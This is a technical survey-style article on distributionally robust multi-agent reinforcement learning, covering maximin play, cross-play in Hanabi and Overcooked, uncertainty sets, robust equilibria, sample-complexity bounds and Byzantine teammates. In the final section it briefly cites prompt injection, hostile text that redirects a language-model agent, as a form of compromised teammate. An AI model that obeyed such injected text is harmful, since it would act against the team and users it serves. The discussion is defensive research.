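# Distributionally robust multi-agent reinforcement learning and its effects on cooperative teams

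## Worst-case values in zero-sum games and in teams

Distributionally robust multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training several agents in a shared environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that has earned more. Ordinary training maximises average reward in a single environment, usually a simulator, with a single set of other agents. Robust training considers a set of environments, opponents or teammates that the agent might meet later, and looks for the behaviour with the best worst-case result across that set.

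Planning for the worst case has practical value. Wang (2026) notes in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that even a small difference between the simulator and the real environment can severely degrade a policy that was optimal in the simulator. Worst-case planning also has a long record in control engineering and in the theory of games between two opponents, where it provides a guarantee while sacrificing little. It is harder to apply to teams because it makes little sense to assume the worst of a teammate who shares the agent's reward, and much of the literature debates what the worst case should be instead.

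### Markov games

The standard model is the Markov game. At each step, all agents choose actions simultaneously, and the current state and their joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953 as a stochastic game and proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, as Solan and Vieille (2015) recount in *Stochastic games*. In a stationary equilibrium, each player's behaviour depends only on the current state, and no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Littman (1994) brought the model to machine learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that the single-agent framework could treat other agents only as a fixed part of the environment.

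An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$U_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big].$$

A best response is a policy that maximises this return against a given policy of the other player.

In a zero-sum game, one player's reward is the negative of the other's. In a team, or common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so a single number $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ measures the whole group's performance. Team members have no conflicting interests, but they can still fail to coordinate, particularly when each sees only part of the state.

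### Maximin against an opponent

The maximin policy is the one whose worst possible return is highest. Its value is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} U(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the agent's policies and $\sigma$ over the opponent's. A one-step example is enough to show how it works. The entries are payoffs to the row player, and the column player receives their negatives.

| | Left | Right |
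|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 1 |
| Down | 2 | 3 |

If the row player must commit to a single row, Down is safer, with a worst case of 2. Randomising guarantees a higher expected payoff. If the row player chooses Up with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $2+2p$ against Left and $3-2p$ against Right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $p=1/4$, where both are 2.5.

The column player can do the same calculation. By playing Left half the time, it holds the row player to exactly 2.5, whichever row comes up. So 2.5 is both the most that the row player can guarantee (the max-min) and the least that the column player can hold it to (the min-max). Neither player gains by deviating alone, so the two cautious policies form an equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 established that the max-min and the min-max are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game once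 players may randomise. Littman used this principle to build a learning algorithm for two agents with opposed goals, and demonstrated it on a simple game in which the optimal policy is also probabilistic.

The row player gives up nothing by playing maximin against a competent opponent, because no policy earns more than 2.5 against one. An incompetent opponent cannot push the payoff below 2.5 either, and in this matrix the column player's mistakes don't change it. If a third column gave the row player 5 in both rows, an opponent who chose it by mistake would give the row player twice the guaranteed amount. Maximin play gives up payoff only against weak opponents, because it doesn't adapt to exploit their mistakes. For example, if the column player always chose Left, a row player who noticed could earn 4 by always choosing Up.

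### A partner's mistake

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains with two small game trees why this reassurance does not hold in a team. In both trees, an AI system chooses left or right, and then a human does the same. In the zero-sum game, the AI system expects the human to choose the reply that is worst for it, so it goes right, where it expects to get 3. The human makes a mistake, and the AI system gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the AI system expects the human to choose the reply that is best for both, so it goes left, expecting a shared reward of 8. The human again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

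The contrast fits into two inequalities. Let $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ be an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, and in the team let it be the best joint policy. Then for every other policy $\sigma$ that the second player might use,

$$\text{zero-sum: } U(\pi^*,\sigma)\ge U(\pi^*,\sigma^*), \qquad \text{team: } J(\pi^*,\sigma)\le J(\pi^*,\sigma^*).$$

An agent that plans for a competent opponent computes a floor. An agent that plans for a competent partner computes a ceiling.

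The reason is that, only in zero-sum games, assuming the other player is good at the game is the same as assuming it does as much harm as possible, since maximising one's own return minimises the opponent's. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to show that an adversary in a zero-sum game is a best-responding opponent. The two assumptions differ in a team, where a good partner helps and a maximally harmful one has to give up its own reward to do the harm.

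An agent can still compute a maximin policy in a team, but the value it guarantees may be of little use. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine are indistinguishable, so strangers who aim for one of them match only one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. Two players who both see this will pick the tenth lever and score 0.9. A maximin player assumes that its partner will choose whichever lever makes the expected score smallest. It therefore does best by choosing almost evenly at random among all ten levers, which guarantees an expected score of about 0.099. This is the correct maximin value, but it is about a ninth of what two sensible strangers could score.

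Carroll and colleagues were criticizing agents that assume an optimal partner, though, not worst-case planning, so their argument doesn't show that robustness is hopeless in teams. If anything, getting 1 after planning on 8 is a reason to hedge somehow.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs agents that are trained together, in the simplest case copies of the same agent. In a zero-sum game, this exposes weaknesses without a separate objective for finding them. If a policy has an exploitable habit, its opponent earns reward by exploiting it, and the policy then earns reward by dropping the habit. Self-play that converges reaches an equilibrium, and the method has produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. But training may not converge, and trained agents can retain flaws that a dedicated adversary finds.

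In a team, the incentive is reversed. A partner that steers the game into a situation its teammate handles badly lowers its own reward, so it learns to avoid such situations. Neither partner has a reason to enter them, so the weakness remains. Lauffer and colleagues say that cooperative self-play avoids the other players' weaknesses and leaves the agents brittle.

Testing whether agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training requires changing their partners. Cross-play does this by pairing agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual two-player definition, in which the first player of each of two joint policies from different runs plays with the second player of the other, and the two returns are averaged. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on such conventions.

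Hu and colleagues measured this gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. They trained twelve models with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network architecture. The four methods were SAD, a strong self-play method, on its own, with either of two additions, and with both. The first addition was an auxiliary task of predicting whether a card is playable. The second, "other-play", shuffles the colours separately for each agent during training so that no convention can depend on a particular colour.

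| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores in the table are nearly constant, while cross-play scores range from near zero to near the maximum. The self-play scores therefore don't show which agents can work with a partner they didn't train with. In one failing pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

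The apparent size of the gap depends on how different the new partners are. A published self-play agent that Hu and colleagues also tested scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, but averaged 9.15 with twenty people from a board-game club. Their other-play agent averaged 15.75 with the same people. Wolski and colleagues asked whether varying only the seed is too easy a test. For other-play in a different cooperative game, they found practically no difference between scores with partners from the same implementation (4.89) and partners from different ones (4.85). This is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one method, which was built to resist arbitrary conventions.

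Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for each soup delivered. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse when paired with a model that imitated human play. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. Agents trained with a separate model of human play did better. The pattern was weaker with 60 real users. Training with the human model gave better results in three of five kitchens and roughly equal results in the other two, perhaps because people adapt to an inflexible partner. Carroll and colleagues concede that the human model may have helped partly by acting more randomly, which exposed the agent to more situations in training. They think this is unlikely to be the full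 explanation, since agents trained with a varied population had the same trouble. Whether variety explains the benefit matters for robust training, because variety can be supplied without any data about people.

### The general robust objective

Both the opponent in a zero-sum game and the unfamiliar partner in a team are things an agent can be wrong about. Distributionally robust optimisation offers a common way to write down such doubts. In operations research it goes back to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older approaches. Stochastic programming optimises the average under one probability distribution and trusts that distribution completely. Robust optimisation drops probabilities and guards against every outcome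 in a set, which can make it too conservative to use. The distributional version keeps the average and takes the worst case over distributions. With returns to maximise instead of losses to minimise, it reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_\rho(P_0)} J(\pi;P).$$

Here $P_0$ is the nominal model, the designer's best guess. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_\rho(P_0)$, called an ambiguity set in some papers, contains every model within a radius $\rho$ of $P_0$.

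At radius zero the set contains only the nominal model, so the formula reduces to ordinary expected return. The effect of a large radius depends on the distance measure. Wang uses total variation, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, which is at most 1. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and a state worth 4 with probability 0.2, while a third state, worth 0, has probability 0 in the nominal model. The ordinary value is 8.8. At radius 0.1 the worst model moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worthless one, and the value drops to 7.8. At radius 0.5 it is 3.8. At radius 1 the set contains every distribution over these states, so the nominal probabilities no longer matter and the value is 0.

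The designer therefore has to use judgement to set the radius. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it can shrink as data accumulate, which makes sense for demand forecasts or friction coefficients, but it is much less clear what data would shrink it for a partner nobody has met.

### What goes into the set

The formula leaves open what $P$ is a model of, and in a multi-agent problem there are three main candidates.

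The uncertainty can be in the environment's dynamics. The agents and their policies are as planned, but the floor is more slippery than in the simulator or the motors respond late. The worst-case analysis treats nature as the adversary, even though the environment has no objective of its own.

The uncertainty can be about the actions of known teammates or opponents. The designer knows how these agents normally behave but worries that some will deviate because of a fault, an attack or further learning. Wang distinguishes robustness to such deviations from robustness to uncertainty in the transition model. The radius of the uncertainty set might be the number of agents that can fail, or the share of steps at which an action goes wrong.

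The uncertainty can also be about an unknown partner's identity or strategy. The agent may have only a set of policies the partner might follow, with no normal behaviour from which to measure deviations. If the set contains only a copy of the agent's own policy, the problem is ordinary self-play. A set of all possible policies includes partners who sabotage the team.

Mathematically, uncertainty about a partner differs little from uncertainty about the environment. Once a partner's policy is fixed, an agent can treat it as part of the environment, and Carroll and colleagues trained their human-aware agents this way, by building the imitation model into the dynamics. The two kinds of uncertainty differ in which uncertainty sets are plausible. A gust of wind can come from any direction, but a teammate who shares the reward has reasons to avoid most harmful actions.

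The main positions on worst-case training differ mostly in which of these uncertainties they hedge against. Robust Markov games, in which each agent values a joint policy by its worst return over a set of transition models, hedge against uncertain dynamics. Training against hostile opponents and compromised teammates hedges against the actions of agents with a known role. Critics who argue from the Stag Hunt, a game where hunting together gives the highest return and hunting alone is safe, are concerned with a partner's choice of strategy, as are those who would minimise regret over possible partners instead of maximising the worst return. These positions conflict less often than their shared vocabulary suggests, because they address different problems. Training a team of drones to cope with any wind, for example, may not prepare it to fly with a drone from another workshop.

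## The case for hedging against a changed environment

The best argument for robust Markov games is that a small error in the model of the environment can shift a game to a very different equilibrium and so do disproportionate damage.

### Two almost identical cities

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game between a fisherman and a police officer. In each round the fisherman fishes legally or illegally, and the officer patrols or stays in. The fisherman loses 1 if he fishes legally. If he fishes illegally, he is punished with probability $p$ and loses 20; otherwise he loses nothing. After 100 punishments he loses his licence. The officer earns more by patrolling if the fishing is illegal and by staying in if it is legal.

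The expected penalty for illegal fishing is $20p$, so the equilibrium depends on whether $p$ is above or below 0.05. Cities A and B differ by only two punishments per thousand illegal trips, but they fall on opposite sides of this threshold. In city A, where $p=0.049$, the only equilibrium is illegal fishing with patrols, and the fisherman loses the licence if the game is long enough. In city B, where $p=0.051$, the only equilibrium is legal fishing without patrols, so the fisherman is never punished.

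Now suppose each player allows for $p$ being wrong by up to 0.005. The fisherman in city A plans for $p=0.054$, which makes illegal fishing cost 1.08 on average, so he fishes legally. The fisherman in city B also fishes legally, and both cities now have the same robust equilibrium.

Near-ties like this matter more in games than in single-agent problems. An agent acting alone loses little by misjudging a near-tie, because the two options are worth almost the same. Here the fisherman's options differ by only 0.02 per round, but the officer's reward falls from about 2.9 to 1 when the fisherman switches. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar feedback loop. A disturbance changes one agent's behaviour, which changes the environment for its peers, and their reactions then change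 the first agent's environment.

The example is stronger evidence that ordinary equilibria are fragile than that hedging fixes the problem. Hedging moves the tipping point from 0.05 to 0.045 but doesn't remove it, so two cities with $p=0.044$ and $p=0.046$ would have the same ordinary equilibrium but different robust ones. Hedging also leaves both players worse off if city A's model is exactly right. Under the robust equilibrium, the fisherman loses 1 per round instead of 0.98, and the officer gets 1 instead of 2.9. How large such losses are in trained teams is an empirical question for later. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues also note that the example is looser than the games they analyse, because $p$ affects the rewards as well as the transitions.

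### From one cautious agent to several

Wang traces the theory to two lines of work. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) studied the robust Markov decision process, in which a single agent plans for the worst transition model in an uncertainty set. They showed that the agent can still plan backwards one step at a time if the set has a suitable structure. Aghassi and Bertsimas studied one-shot games in which the players are unsure of the payoffs. Kardeş and colleagues (2011) combined the two lines in discounted stochastic games, where each player guards against errors in the game's data, and proved that equilibria exist.

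Zhang, Sun and colleagues turned this into a learning problem in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020). They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation often did poorly on the track. In their games, nature picks the worst admissible model for each agent separately. A stationary equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact.

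Their formulation covers uncertain rewards and transitions, but their algorithms handle only uncertain rewards. They report that these algorithms beat several non-robust methods in simulated cooperative and competitive tasks. This is evidence that hedging helps when agents have the wrong reward model, but weaker evidence that it helps when transitions change, as when floors are slippery or motors respond late. One version is based on Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and their proof that it converges requires restrictive conditions.

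### What nature may change

Most later work uses a fixed number of steps $H$, without discounting, and puts the uncertainty in the transitions. The nominal model has one row for each combination of step $h$, state $s$ and joint action $a$. A row is the probability distribution over next states. Agent $i$ with radius $\rho_i$ considers every row within that distance of the nominal one:

$$\mathcal{U}_i=\prod_{h,s,a}\big\{q:\ \mathrm{TV}\big(q,P_{0,h}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho_i\big\}.$$

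TV is the total-variation distance. The product sign means that each row can vary independently of the others, and sets with this property are called rectangular. Rectangularity makes backward planning possible. Without it, as Farhat and colleagues note, even a single agent's robust problem can be NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

This convenience makes the hedge more pessimistic. If a warehouse floor is slipperier than the simulator's, it is probably slipperier everywhere by a similar amount. But a rectangular set lets nature make it slippery at one crossing and sticky at the next, whichever is worse for the agent. Wang proves that the values stay the same even if nature picks each row after seeing the history and the current joint action. The hedge therefore covers an environment that reacts to the team, which is usually far more than the designer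 was worried about.

The calculation at each row is the robust backup, the lowest expected future value that nature can impose:

$$\mathcal{T}_\rho(p,u)=\min_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,u(s').$$

Here $p$ is the nominal row and $u(s')$ is the value of continuing from state $s'$. The robust Bellman equation applies the backup from the last step to the first:

$$V_{i,h}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a)+\mathcal{T}_{\rho_i}\big(P_{0,h}(\cdot\mid s,a),V_{i,h+1}\big)\Big].$$

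Suppose two robots have to move a heavy load. If they carry it together, they finish the job, worth 10, with probability 0.7 and drop the load, worth 0, with probability 0.3. If they split the load and carry the parts separately, they always end up with a half-finished job worth 6. Neither plan earns an immediate reward. In the worst case at radius 0.3, 0.3 of the probability moves from the finished job to the dropped load, and the value of carrying together falls from 7 to 4. The same shift lowers the value of carrying separately only from 6 to 4.2, because a dropped load then loses 6 rather than 10. The robots now prefer to work separately because that plan has the higher worst-case value.

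A popular alternative is the contamination set, which Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use. With radius $\rho$, the nominal row applies with weight $1-\rho$ and an arbitrary row, chosen by nature, with weight $\rho$. The backup has a simple formula:

$$(1-\rho)\sum_{s'}p(s')u(s')+\rho\min_{s'}u(s').$$

| Plan | Nominal value | Total variation, radius 0.3 | Contamination, radius 0.3 |
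|---|---|---|---|
| Carry together | 7 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Carry separately | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

With contamination, the robots still carry the load together. The formula shrinks every plan's expected future value by the same factor and adds the same constant, so it gives the future less weight but can't reverse the order of two plans with equal immediate rewards. Farhat and colleagues point out that robust learning with a contamination set is equivalent to an ordinary problem with a particular discount factor. This hedge is easy to compute, but it might disappoint a designer who wanted the robots to avoid fragile plans.

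### Robust equilibria

Once each agent has a robust value for every joint policy, the usual equilibrium definitions carry over. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues require, for every agent $i$ and starting state $s$,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the behaviour of everyone except agent $i$, and each value is the worst over agent $i$'s own uncertainty set. If the agents randomise independently, $\pi$ is a robust Nash equilibrium. If their actions may be correlated, it is a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. One can picture a mediator who draws a joint action and privately tells each agent its part. No agent can raise its worst-case return by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator while the others obey. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, an agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ this way.

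Learning theory mostly aims for coarse correlated equilibria because Nash equilibria are hard to compute, even in two-player games with general payoffs, and the number of samples needed to learn one can grow exponentially with the number of players. Simple learning methods can produce coarse correlated equilibria. If every agent does nearly as well over time as its best fixed action would have done, the distribution of their joint actions over the course of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

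Hedging turns a game of $n$ agents into a game of $2n$ players, because each agent has its own nature. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, stress that a zero-sum game then stops being zero-sum. Suppose two players bet one point on a fair coin toss. At radius 0.2, each player assumes the coin will come up against it 70% of the time, and so values the toss at −0.4. The values sum to −0.8, and the equality of max-min and min-max that made worst-case play attractive between opponents no longer holds in general.

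Similarly, two robots on a team can disagree about the best plan, even though they share a reward, if they use different radii. If both use radius 0.3, they agree that carrying the load separately is better, at 4.2 against 4 for carrying it together. If one of them instead trusts the model completely, it prefers carrying the load together, at 7 against 6, while its partner still prefers carrying it separately.

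### Why averaging fails

In an ordinary game, an agent can learn the value of an action without keeping track of what the others did. It acts, observes the next state, and averages over many tries. The average accounts for how often the others choose each of their actions. Wang gives a two-state example in which this shortcut fails for robust values.

One state is worth 0 and the other is worth 1. The other agents choose between two actions with equal probability. The first leads for certain to the worthless state and the second to the valuable one. The radius is 1/2. In the first case the future is already worth 0 and nature has nothing to take away. In the second, nature moves half the probability to the worthless state, which leaves 1/2. The average of the two backups is

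$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14.$$

If the agent averages the rows first, it gets a single row with probability 1/2 on each state. Nature can then move all the probability off the valuable state, so the backup is 0. The order matters because nature has a separate allowance for each row. When the rows stay separate, the allowance for the first row has no effect, because the outcome there is already as bad as possible. Merging the rows lets nature use its full allowance to take probability off the valuable state.

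So an agent that merges its observations computes the value for a different, more pessimistic model. No formula applied to a single observation can correct this. For any score that the agent assigns to one observed next state, the expected score on the merged row is the average of the expected scores on the two separate rows. The correct values on the separate rows are 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4, but the correct value on the merged row is 0.

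Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues get around this by assuming a generative model, a simulator that can be started from any state with any joint action, and sampling every row equally often. With ten agents and five actions each, there are $5^{10}$ rows, or nearly 9.8 million, for each state and step. The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of agents, which researchers call the curse of multiagency.

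### Three ways around the curse

Jiao and Li avoid this problem by using the contamination set. Its backup is linear in the row, so the order of averaging does not matter, and the agents can learn much as they would in an ordinary game.

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep total variation but change what it surrounds. For each of its own actions, agent $i$ first averages the nominal rows over what the others are likely to do:

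$$\bar P_i(\cdot\mid s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,a_i)}\big[P_0(\cdot\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

It then considers every distribution within distance $\rho_i$ of this average. The uncertainty set now depends on the joint policy, since changing the policy changes the average at the set's centre. In the two-state example, the agent's value is 0 by definition.

This makes the set cover changes in the other agents' behaviour. Suppose the others in the example stop mixing evenly and always choose the action that leads to the worthless state. The averaged row moves from an even split to certainty of the worthless state, a distance of exactly 1/2, so the hedge covers the change. The standard set doesn't cover it, because it allows changes in what follows from each joint action but not in how often the others choose each of their actions. Shi, Gai and colleagues accordingly describe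 the agent as facing an overall environment that can manipulate both the dynamics and the other players' policies.

The argument for this choice comes from behavioural economics, where people in experiments tend to apply their caution to the expected outcome of everyone else's play, not separately to each thing the others might do. The model may therefore describe people better, but this doesn't show that it is a better objective for a team of machines. The set is an imprecise way to hedge against teammates' deviations, because it covers only their effect on the next state, not on the immediate reward. It also doesn't distinguish a teammate's fault from a gust of wind that leads to the same state.

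Wang keeps the standard total-variation set and draws more samples in each round. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, the agents repeatedly play a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the robust backups of the values already computed for the next step. In every round they draw a joint action, and the simulator returns a batch of $n$ next states for that state and joint action. Each agent computes the robust backup from the batch, using its own radius and values, and shifts towards actions that have done well.

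The batch keeps the bias small but doesn't remove it. The expected estimate is off by at most the gap between the best and worst continuation values divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states there are. All the agents share one batch, so a round needs no more simulator calls with ten agents than with two.

### What the bounds amount to

All four papers bound the number of simulator samples that suffice to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate robust equilibrium. The bounds depend on the number of states $S$, the horizon $H$, the action counts $A_i$ and $D=\min\{H,1/\rho\}$, where $\rho$ is the smallest radius any agent uses. The table gives each bound and its value per state for ten agents with five actions each, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

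| Paper | Uncertainty set | Bound | $D=2$ | $D=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | Total variation | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.0 trillion | 9.8 trillion |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million | 50 million |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Total variation around the averaged row | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 1.0 trillion | 5.0 trillion |
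| Wang | Total variation | $SH^5D^4\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 80 billion | 50 trillion |

Only the first and last rows give sample bounds for the same problem. At $D=2$, Wang's bound is about 24 times smaller than the older one. At $D=10$ it is about five times larger, even though it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, because the factor $D^4/\varepsilon^4$ outweighs the saving from the smaller action term. In this example the two bounds are equal at $D\approx 5.8$, a radius of about 0.17. With twelve agents instead of ten, Wang's bound would be smaller at $D=10$ too.

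These figures compare growth rates and aren't forecasts of how many samples a training run would use. The constant in Wang's proof, for instance, can be as large as 8,224. Wang attributes the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$ to needing both many rounds and a large batch in each round, and doesn't claim that it is unavoidable. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues prove a lower bound that replaces the product of the action counts with the largest count. Here that gives 1 million samples per state at $D=2$, far below 80 billion. Their bound also assumes that the learner fixes its sampling plan in advance, whereas Wang's algorithm chooses rows as it goes. The gap is much smaller for contamination sets. Jiao and Li prove upper and lower bounds that match except that the upper bound uses the sum of the action counts where the lower bound uses the largest count, a factor of ten in this example.

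A stronger hedge is easier to learn because each backup shrinks the gap between the best and worst futures by a factor of $1-\rho$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many steps remain. At a radius of 1/2, which $D=2$ requires, what happens next can change an agent's future value by at most 2. There is less to estimate because the agent largely ignores differences between distant futures. So the newest bound looks best when nature can redirect half the probability at every step, and few designers would want to hedge that heavily.

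### Computation and harder settings

Having enough samples doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is easy to compute. Wang reports a result by McMahan and colleagues that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player zero-sum games where only the rewards are uncertain. PPAD is a class of equilibrium-type problems for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. Linear programming easily solves an ordinary two-player zero-sum matrix game, so hedging can make an easy problem hard. This is one more reason why the learning papers use coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria.

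Other work does not assume a simulator that can start from any state. Farhat and colleagues study agents that learn online, using only the data they collect by acting in the nominal environment from start to finish. Under a total-variation uncertainty set, the changed environment can send them to states that they never reach in the nominal one, so they cannot learn from experience how bad those states are. Their regret is the total amount by which their policies fall short of equilibrium over all episodes. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode does not shrink toward zero.

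One remedy is to assume known failure states, with no reward and no exit, so that the agents know the worst destination without visiting it. The other is to measure distance from the nominal model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which excludes any transition to which that model assigns probability zero. This solves the data problem by ruling out surprises that might well matter to a robust team. It also leads to a bound containing $e^{2H^2}$, or $e^{200}$ at horizon 10, although Farhat and colleagues say that a term that depends on the smallest transition probability can replace it.

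They also suggested that dependence on the number of joint actions "may be inevitable" in online robust games. Wang later showed that it is avoidable with a simulator and coarse correlated equilibria. The two findings are compatible because the online lower bound concerns Nash equilibria, for which Wang notes that exponential growth is expected even without robustness. It seems to be an open question whether agents can learn robust coarse correlated equilibria online without this dependence on the number of joint actions, under equally general conditions.

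Some systems, such as warehouse fleets and communication networks, run indefinitely, so average reward per step is a more natural measure for them than total reward over $H$ steps. Roch and Wang construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no stationary robust Nash equilibrium. A small change in an agent's policy can allow the worst-case model to trap the system in a different part of the state space, so the long-run average jumps. They prove that equilibria exist if all states are reachable from one another under every policy and admissible model, and also under a weaker connectivity condition. A discounted robust equilibrium is then a good approximation when the discount factor is close to 1.

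For large state spaces, Wang points to extensions that describe states by features and assume the relevant quantities are linear in them. Gai and Shi do this for uncertainty sets centred on the averaged row, and Zheng and Lin do it for online learning. These extensions help when the features fit the problem well, which is itself a modelling assumption.

### What a robust equilibrium leaves out

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, but the team as a whole can still do poorly. Collecting more samples can't fix this, because it follows from the definition of equilibrium.

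Suppose the two robots choose simultaneously between lifting and waiting. They reach a state worth 10 if both lift, 4 if both wait, and 0 if they disagree. At radius 0.2, the backups are 8, 3.2 and 0. Both lifting is a robust Nash equilibrium. So is both waiting, since a robot that lifts alone lowers the worst-case value from 3.2 to 0. The second equilibrium satisfies the definition exactly, but gives the team less than half of what it could guarantee. A coarse correlated equilibrium can also mix the two. Wang's theorem, like the others, guarantees an approximate equilibrium, but not the best one.

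If the robots share a reward and a radius, and both observe the full state, a central planner can do better by treating each joint action as the single action of one large agent and solving the resulting robust Markov decision process. The best joint policy is then also a robust Nash equilibrium, because no robot can improve the team's value by deviating alone. But the planner again needs a table of all joint actions, and robots that must act on separate observations can't simply follow it. Robust value factorisation is meant to address these problems by splitting the team's worst-case value into parts that individual agents can use.

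The guarantee also assumes that every other agent follows the joint policy. If one training run settles on lifting and another on waiting, a pair with one robot from each run would score 0, even on the floor where they trained.

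## The case for training against hostile opponents and compromised teammates

A robust equilibrium accounts for an unexpectedly slippery floor, but it assumes that every robot still follows the plan. That assumption fails when a robot's motor breaks or an attacker takes control of it. Researchers call such teammates Byzantine, after a 1982 problem in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, point out that a compromised agent is harder to handle than one that stops, because it keeps acting and looks functional. Screening its messages doesn't undo the harm, which comes from its actions. One of their examples is prompt injection, where hostile text redirects an agent built on a language model.

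A compromised teammate can harm a team by much more than the loss of its own contribution. Li, Guo and colleagues let an adversary control one of four units fighting three enemies in the video game *StarCraft II* (*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, 2023). In one battle, the compromised unit walked away, two teammates followed it, and the last one faced all three enemies alone. Following is sensible in ordinary training because a teammate that moves away usually does so for a good reason.

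An attacker also has an easier learning problem than the team. Once the team's policies are frozen for deployment, the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the most harmful policy, and Li and colleagues prove that one always exists. Self-play doesn't prepare the team for such an attack, because partners who share a reward learn to avoid each other's weaknesses. The designer therefore has to include hostile behaviour in training for the team to encounter it before deployment.

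### From a worst case to a learned adversary

The oldest method of this kind is minimax-Q, Littman's 1994 algorithm for zero-sum games. Where ordinary Q-learning stores a value for each of the agent's own actions, minimax-Q stores a value $Q(s,a,o)$ for each pair of an own action $a$ and an opponent's action $o$. After each step it moves the stored value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

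$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a,o)+\eta\,\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second line is the maximin calculation for a one-step game, which a linear program solves.

Suppose a state has the same stored values as the earlier matrix game, where Up earns 4 against Left and 1 against Right, and Down earns 2 against Left and 3 against Right. Minimax-Q assigns the state a value of 2.5. If the opponent has always played Left, ordinary Q-learning learns values of 4 for Up and 2 for Down, so it always chooses Up. That is the best reply to the opponent's past behaviour, but an opponent who notices can switch to Right and hold the agent to 1. The values Minimax-Q learns don't depend on how the opponent played in training, as long as each action comes up often enough for the agent to learn its value.

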